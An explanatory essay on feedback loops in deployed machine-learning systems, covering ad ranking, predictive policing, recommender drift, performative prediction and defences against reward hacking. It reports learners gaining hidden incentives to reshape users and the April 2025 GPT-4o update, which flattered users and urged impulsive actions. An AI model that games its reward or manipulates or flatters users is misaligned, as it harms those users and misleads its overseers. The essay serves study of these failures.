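There is a reasonable case for the classification. The quoted saying doesn't mention strong optimisation, and in both the deceptive ads and the type-size example, clicks become less trustworthy once the system acts on them. Giving popularity less influence also limits the damage from a loop, as it does with deceptive ads. In the toy model with unequal ads, the better ad ends up ahead when *k* is 0.5, but the worse one can win when *k* is 2.

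But the two failures need different tests and remedies, which is a stronger reason to keep them apart. Suppose the site shows all its ads at random for a while, equally often and in the same type. The ad that a loop had favoured loses its advantage, and clicks again show which ad is better. The deceptive ads still get clicks on 10% of displays, since people click them for the same bad reason as before. Conversely, removing every deceptive ad does nothing about the loop. An engineer who treats the loop as an ordinary case of Goodhart's law may look for a better measure than clicks, when clicks would work with better data.

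The definition also leaves out loops that do harm without amplifying anything, such as the items that keep swapping places. Another example is the underrated ad that never appears, so the system learns nothing about it and the error stays the same. The classification fits the saying, but it does not match the paper's explanation of the law or cover all the loops that the ad engineers had described.

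### The 2016 defences applied to the ad loop

Amodei and colleagues proposed ten preliminary defences against reward hacking and warned that a full solution seemed very difficult. The list does not include randomised exploration, which the ad engineers relied on. Amodei and colleagues specifically mentioned feedback only for reward pretraining, but several of the other defences can also be applied to the ad loop.

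The same hypothetical case illustrates all of them. In normal type, users click ad A on 4% of displays and ad B on 5%. Larger type doubles an ad's click rate, and A has it by accident, so A gets 8%. The system ignores type size when it estimates click rates and gives the larger type to the ad with the higher estimate, so A will keep the larger type.

Reward pretraining means learning the reward function in advance and then keeping it fixed, so that the agent's actions cannot change it. In an ad system, engineers could train a click model on a log with random type sizes and never update it. The model would predict click rates of 4% for A and 5% for B, so B would get the larger type, and later clicks could not change the order. This stops the loop through the training data if the type sizes in the log were random. A model trained on the old system's log would permanently rate A at 8%.

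A fixed model can't learn anything more, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out. This is a serious drawback for ads. If advertisers replace 5% of their ads each week, then after ten weeks about 40% of the ads are ones the model has never seen. It can make a guess about a new ad from its wording and keywords, but it can't correct a bad guess. The engineers could refit the model every week on a small randomised share of traffic, but then the randomisation would be the main protection against feedback loops. Fixing the model also doesn't stop the loops that bypass training. A headline model with fixed weights still responds to a count of last week's clicks, and users who see too many poor ads still learn to ignore them.

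Reward capping limits how much reward an agent can earn. The reward for a single display in an ad system already has a cap, because a user either clicks or doesn't. The loop causes harm over many displays, and Amodei and colleagues noted that designers might need to cap the total reward instead of the reward at each step. A cap on type size is easier to apply here. If the largest permitted type raises clicks by only 20%, A gets 4.8%, which is less than B's 5%, so B gets the larger type and keeps it. If B's click rate in normal type were 4.5%, A would stay ahead. With this cap, the loop can still favour the wrong ad, but only one that is at most about 17% worse than its rival. The cap also makes the best ads less prominent, so they are harder for users to find and the company earns less revenue.

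Variable indifference would make an agent optimise some quantities without trying to influence others. Amodei and colleagues presented it more as a goal than a method and suggested a connection to counterfactual reasoning. In the ad system, the aim would be to reward an ad for its appeal and ignore the clicks due to its type size. A simple version divides A's 8% by two, which gives 4% and puts B first. Ad engineers had been making this kind of correction for position since at least 2007.

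This defence stops the loop if the correction is accurate. If the model assumes that larger type raises clicks by only 50%, it rates A at 5.3%, and A still ranks above B. Bottou's table shows that such an error can also make the order unstable. Engineers would need to measure the effect of type size separately for different kinds of search, which again requires varying it at random on some pages. Amodei and colleagues expected a similar difficulty and warned that designers must select the quantities they really care about, not imperfect substitutes.

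Combining several rewards could also help, because it is harder for one fault to affect all of them. Bing already used human judges to rate the relevance of ads, and the loop does not influence judges who see every ad in the same plain type. Suppose their ratings, on the same scale as the click rates, are 4 for A and 5 for B. If the system averages the click rate and the rating, A scores 6 and B scores 5, so A keeps the larger type. If it uses the lower of the two numbers, A scores 4 and B scores 5, so B gets the larger type. Amodei and colleagues mentioned averages and minimums as possible ways to combine rewards without choosing between them, but only the minimum works in this example.

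"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also warned that some bad behaviour raises all the rewards together. If the second reward were purchases, and one in ten people who clicked either ad bought something, A would also lead on purchases, with 0.8 per 100 displays against 0.5 for the other ad. Independent ratings avoid this problem, but they are expensive for a company with hundreds of thousands of ads. If the system takes the minimum of the two rewards, clicks also no longer matter for any ad that the judges rate below its click rate, so the system learns less from its users.

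The last idea on the 2016 list, the trip wire, would detect a loop without stopping it. Designers deliberately include a weakness that a well-behaved system should not exploit, and watch whether the system exploits it. An ad company could enter two copies of the same ad under different names. Their estimated click rates will differ by chance at first, but the difference should shrink as clicks accumulate. If it persists or grows, the cause must be how the system displays the copies, since users have no other reason to prefer one. This test could catch the error in the example of A and B, which a comparison of predicted and observed clicks would miss.

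## What the 2016 agenda left out, and how it fared up to 2026

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the ad engineers' papers but adopts only part of their practice. The table lists each omitted practice with the passage in the paper that comes closest to it.

| Left out in 2016 | Who had worked on it | Nearest passage in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Logged randomisation as a routine safeguard | Engineers at Yahoo and Bing | Exploration as a danger that designers should limit |
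| Companion measures for slow effects | Bing, with relevance ratings and advertiser surplus | Combining several rewards |
| Loops between separate systems | Google's engineers, in 2015 | A remark that faults can go unnoticed inside a larger system |
| People who adapt | Bing, with its user and advertiser loops | A worry that an agent might manipulate or coerce people |
| Gradual change that short tests miss | Google's ads group | A mention of drifting data, which the paper sets aside for simplicity |

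Production engineers and the 2016 agenda differed most over randomisation. Engineers at Yahoo and Bing deliberately added random choices because they otherwise couldn't tell from their logs how a different system would have performed. Amodei and colleagues discussed random choices mainly as something that might wreck a robot helicopter, and noted that epsilon-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Both approaches were reasonable for their own cases, since a badly chosen headline loses one click while a bad manoeuvre can destroy a helicopter. But an engineer who had read only the 2016 paper would have had little reason to randomise a small share of decisions and record the probability of each choice.

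### Why the agenda looked elsewhere

Amodei and colleagues thought that systems which only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with machines that control industrial processes, where people may be unable to correct a mistake in time. If a feedback loop went wrong in an ad system, they expected the company to lose some revenue until engineers replaced the system. The experiments they proposed for reward hacking all used versions of the "delusion box", an environment in which a program can distort its perceptions so that it appears to earn a high reward. They proposed no experiment with a feedback loop through users or training data.

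Amodei and colleagues chose this emphasis because of where they thought the field was heading. Reinforcement learning was tying programs more closely to their surroundings, agents and environments were becoming more complex, and systems were gaining autonomy. An ad auction can only choose among the ads in front of it, whereas an agent that acts for a long time in a rich environment may find a way to get reward that nobody listed in advance, and it then has no reason to stop using it. They also wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately, and reward hacking had so far been studied mostly in theory.

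This is a good argument for studying agents. The argument for worrying less about recommendations is weaker, because it is based on the revenue a company loses from a broken loop. When an ad system fails, revenue falls and somebody notices. In other uses of the same technology, the harm falls on people who neither own the system nor appear in its measurements.

### Police patrols as an urn

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated PredPol, one such program, on data from Oakland and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguished reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Only the discovered incidents depend on where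 the software sent the officers.

Ensign and colleagues explained this result with a version of Pólya's urn. One officer patrols two neighbourhoods, each represented by a colour of ball in the urn. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Ideally, each neighbourhood's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

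If the two crime rates are equal, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is 52%. The toy model of popularity behaves the same way when *k* is 1 and one ad is slightly better.

Incidents reported by residents weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for each neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols, given the weight placed on each kind of incident. The table applies it to the same two neighbourhoods, assuming that residents also report crime at its true rate.

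| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 11% neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 1 | 52% |

A small amount of data from outside the loop removes most of the error. The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with 609 and 379 recorded incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. Based on the estimated rates, the first should get 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model used only discovered incidents, it converged on sending every patrol there over 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each. When it gave equal weight to discovered incidents and outside data, it still sent too many, about 60% according to the formula.

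Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If officers go to the first neighbourhood on 90% of days and the second on the other 10%, the system drops 90% of the incidents they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. With equal crime rates, each neighbourhood then contributes the same number of records, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Dividing each record by the probability of the visit would have the same effect on average, as in the importance weighting at Yahoo and Bing. Ensign and colleagues traced the idea to survey statistics from 1952, and they cite none of the ad papers.

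Like importance weighting, the remedy needs choices made partly by chance, with known probabilities. Ensign and colleagues had their simulation of PredPol choose at random in proportion to its forecasts. In 300 one-year runs, the unmodified program's allocations varied widely between runs. After the correction, they fluctuated around the right share but were still noisy.

All of this assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, in which case their correction might fail. The study also simulated patrols rather than following a real police force. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That finding concerns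 where the predictions fell, and separating the loop's effect from bias in the original records would require a randomised log, which police forces do not normally keep.

### Users whose tastes move

Exploration at Yahoo corrected the system's estimates of what users liked, on the assumption that what the site showed them did not change their tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind dropped that assumption in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They wanted to separate two effects that people often confuse. The "filter bubble" is the narrowing of what a system shows, and the "echo chamber" is the change in a person's interests after repeated exposure.

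In their simulations, a number *μ* represents the user's interest in an item, and the user clicks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*μ*)). After each display, *μ* rises by an amount *δ* if the user clicked and falls by *δ* if not. If *δ* is 0.01 and *μ* starts at 1, the user initially clicks 73% of the time. Clicks outnumber non-clicks, so interest tends to rise, which makes clicks more likely. After about 390 displays, the user clicks 98% of the time.

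Jiang and colleagues called a user's interests degenerate if they drift arbitrarily far from where they began. They proved that this happens with certainty if an item keeps appearing for ever and the expected drift continues outwards at both extremes. They then compared five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from 100 over 5,000 steps:

- One chose at random.
- One, the "oracle", knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the top five.
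- One, the "optimal oracle", showed the items with the largest *δ*.
- Two were bandit algorithms, which had to learn from clicks. One used a confidence bonus like LinUCB's, and the other, Thompson sampling, drew a plausible click rate for each item and showed the highest draws.

Every recommender except the random one quickly narrowed to five items. The optimal oracle changed the user fastest, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, the confidence bonus and random choice. Perfect knowledge of the user therefore made the problem worse, whereas better estimates solve it in an ad system where tastes are fixed. Adding a little noise to the oracle's choices also sped up the drift in the user's tastes, because it uncovered items the user could become even more attached to. More noise slowed the drift.

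Random choice alone only delays the drift. In the example above, a system that always shows the item needs about 390 steps to bring the user to 98%, and one that picks five items in 100 at random needs about 7,800. Continually adding new items could stop the drift by keeping any single item from appearing too often. Random choice and the confidence bonus stopped it even when the pool grew only with the square root of time, while Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time. Neither oracle stopped the drift at any growth rate tested. A news site gets much of this protection automatically, because today's articles replace yesterday's.

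Jiang and colleagues wrote that interest in every item must become extreme, but in their simulation they drew *δ* uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01, so it is negative for about half the items. For those items, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, and strong interest or dislike tends to fade. Their proof of runaway interest does not cover these items. The five items that a click-seeking system settles on still have positive *δ*, so the ranking of the algorithms is plausible. The simulation had one artificial user, and they noted that nobody can observe a real user's interests directly.

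### Learners that profit from changing people

In these simulations the recommenders changed users as a by-product. Krueger, whom Amodei and colleagues had thanked for comments on the 2016 paper, asked when a learning program would come to exploit such changes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a program's data caused by its own behaviour. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

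Krueger and colleagues called the incentive to do this "hidden" if the learning program would not act on it, even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if the program would learn to act on it. Google's engineers had used "hidden" for loops that people fail to notice, so a loop can be hidden in one sense but not the other.

To find out what reveals an incentive, they built very small tests. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice:

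| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and takes one point from the next. A program that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the program to value only the immediate reward, so it should defect. They counted cooperation as failure because it meant the program had responded to its influence over its own future. Likewise, a short-sighted recommender is safer because it gains nothing from reshaping its users.

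Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a common tuning technique that trains many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the test. Copies that happened to cooperate left themselves better conditions, so they scored higher and were copied more often, although nobody had changed the reward. One ordinary algorithm, Q-learning, also failed in three of five runs without this tuning, apparently because it credited its current choice with the effects of the previous one.

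Their remedy was context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment, so a learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping reduced cooperation to almost normal levels, though it stayed as high as 20% in some small populations with frequent replacement.

Bing's experiments did something similar by accident, because they randomised page views and so could not measure users' slow reactions. This was a blind spot for the engineers, but it also removed an incentive for a program that picks the best-scoring version to manipulate users. Companies need long-run measures to find out how a system affects people, but a system trained to raise those measures may learn to do so by changing people.

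Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increased users' interest in its topic, and users stayed or left depending on how much they liked the top story. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. In most runs a single type of user eventually dominated. Among learners with less than 60% accuracy, those trained this way caused less change than ordinary learners. This gives some support to the 2016 emphasis on capable agents, since only the stronger learners exploited the loop. Context swapping did not work well here. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment tests how training affects the speed of the drift, not whether news sites cause it.

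### When retraining settles

An engineer who finds that users have changed usually retrains the model on new data, and the new model changes users again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process stabilizes. They called a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

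Let *θ* stand for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear when that model is in use. Each round of retraining chooses the settings with the smallest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

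*ε* < *γ*/*β*

*ε* limits how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit, *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For a squared error on a single number, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is *ε* < 1. The weekly count of headline clicks likewise settled as long as each click led to less than one extra click.

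One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows that retraining can settle on a model that predicts accurately but doesn't recover how users would behave without its influence. A site has two equally large groups of users, and without that influence 60% of one and 40% of the other would click. The model predicts 50% + *θ* for the first group and 50% − *θ* for the second, and its predictions raise the first group's click rate by *θ*/4 and lower the second's by the same amount. Starting from *θ* = 0, retraining gives a *θ* of 10 percentage points, then 12.5, then 13.1, and settles at 13.3. The final model predicts that 63.3% of the first group will click, and 63.3% do, compared with 60% without its influence.

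The model with the smallest error is different from the stable model. With *θ* at 20 points, the model predicts that 70% of the first group will click and only 65% do, yet its average squared error is 0.230, against 0.232 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions push the two groups' click rates further apart, and rates further from 50% are easier to predict. Ordinary retraining never finds this solution, because it treats the latest data as given. A method that minimised the error including the model's influence would find it, but Krueger and colleagues' tests count that behaviour as failure. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and error-minimising models lie close together when *ε* is small.

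Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose that any prediction of at least one half makes the outcome 0 and any lower prediction makes it 1, much as a forecast of a clear road draws drivers to it. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Bottou's two search results swapped places after every update for a similar reason.

Perdomo and colleagues also assumed that the same model always produces the same data, whenever it is in use. This excludes any system whose data also depends on its past, including the weekly count during its first week, users who take three months to learn to ignore ads, and Pólya's urn. Their theory dealt with strong and weak influence but added almost nothing to the 2016 paper's treatment of gradual change. Later researchers relaxed the assumption, and a survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes one model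 in which a system loses its users' trust when its predictions are inaccurate.

### Strong influence and stable signals

The condition on *ε* is reassuring only if the model's influence is small. Hardt, one of the four researchers behind the 2020 theory, took up the other case six years later. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considered outcomes with two parts, one that the model cannot affect and one that follows its predictions. For a video site, the stable part might be a video's quality, and the other part the extra watch time that comes from displaying the video prominently:

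average watch time = *α* × quality + *β* × predicted watch time

In this formula, *β* is the strength of the model's influence, not the *β* in the stability condition. If it is above 1, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. To prevent this, Hardt adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to *δ* times the square of the prediction. (This is not Jiang and colleagues' *δ*.) Each new prediction is then the average watch time divided by 1 + *δ*, and retraining converges whenever *β* is between 0 and 1 + *δ*.

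In a hypothetical case, *α* is 1, *β* is 2, and videos A and B have qualities of 4 and 5. The site starts by badly overrating A.

| Round | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, *δ* = 3 | B, *δ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 5.00 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 44 | 31 | 3.50 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 92 | 67 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 188 | 139 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| Long run | No limit | No limit | 2.00 | 2.50 |

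The penalty lets B overtake A in the fourth round, even though the model's influence is twice as strong as the quality signal. Without it, A would keep its accidental lead forever. The predictions end up in the right proportion but far below the 8 and 10 minutes that people actually watch. An ad auction could rank ads with such estimates, but it would have to rescale its reserve prices.

The result gives less reason to fear that every strong loop will run away, and it suggests an easy safeguard that the ad papers did not discuss in these terms. In its simplest form, the safeguard also requires the influence to be equally strong for every item. If prominence helped A more, with *β* at 2.5, A would settle at 2.67 and beat the better video. The safeguard fails for the same reason in Bottou's example, where position effects differ between searches.

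Hardt's proof also requires that the model never remove any kind of item completely, though it may change how often each kind appears. An ad that is never shown violates this condition, so a site still needs exploration before the theorem applies. The theorem also doesn't cover Jiang and colleagues' simulated users, because past displays keep changing their interests until little of their original taste remains.

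Hardt also showed how to measure a loop from three successive models. A's predictions with the penalty go from 8 to 5 to 3.5, so they change by −3 and then by −1.5. The ratio of the changes is 0.5, and multiplying it by 1 + *δ* recovers the influence of 2. An engineer could do this without a randomised experiment, but only if nothing else changed in the meantime. In Hardt's equations for a drifting environment, the ratio no longer isolates the influence, and Bing complained about its logs because other teams kept changing the system.

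A stable outcome can also be a bad one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that methods aiming for stability may favour models that produce less varied data, which can increase bias. It describes a variant of retraining that protects underrepresented groups.

### Rival systems and people with plans

The 2020 theory covers a single model facing a population. In the 2023 survey, several players who retrain at the same time also converge to stable points, under suitable conditions on their loss functions. This is the closest theory has come to describing the two investment companies in Google's 2015 paper. But a company that cannot see its rival's model would struggle to check those conditions, and Google's engineers were worried about systems that nobody had declared.

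Perdomo and colleagues summarised people's reactions in one number, *ε*, without making any claim about motives. In their simulated example, loan applicants lower each feature they can change by *ε* times its weight in the bank's model. If the number of open credit lines has a weight of 0.4 and *ε* is 0.5, every applicant reduces it by 0.2 units, while their chance of repaying stays the same. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts this approach with models that start from what people want. The Bing engineers had used the second approach when they calculated an advertiser's next bid from the value of a click.

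Neither approach fits users who act together. Baumann's dissertation describes strategies listeners can use together to steer a music recommender towards emerging artists. An engineer who treated their clicks as independent opinions would misinterpret them, much as a click model misattributes the effect of a large font.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

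OpenAI trains such models to score highly on several reward signals at once. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

The account describes at most one pass through a feedback loop. People rated replies from earlier versions of ChatGPT, those ratings helped to train the update, and OpenAI withdrew it. To close the loop, ratings of the sycophantic model would have had to train its successor, and OpenAI reports no such step. The failure is closer to Goodhart's law, because OpenAI used approval as a proxy for usefulness. Randomised exploration would have helped little, because people would still have liked flattering replies chosen at random, just as they still click on deceptive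 ads shown at random.

Other lessons from the ad engineers apply more directly. Bing used human judges' relevance ratings alongside clicks because users' immediate responses can mislead, and Google's ads group found that a short test can get even the direction of a long-run effect wrong. OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its offline tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier post about the update, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

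OpenAI did not publish how it combined its signals, but the method matters. In the earlier example of two ads, averaging the rewards let the inflated score win, but taking the lower one did not. OpenAI also suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together caused the problem. Sculley and colleagues had summarised this kind of difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

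One possible loop did run inside the product. ChatGPT can remember facts from a user's earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen cases in which this memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The memory resembles the count of last week's clicks, because it carries the results of past replies into the next one without retraining. A test with new users, or one that lasted a few days, could easily miss the loop.

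The case also bears on the 2016 remark about systems that only make recommendations. The model had only written to these users, but OpenAI treated the update as a safety matter and mentioned mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.
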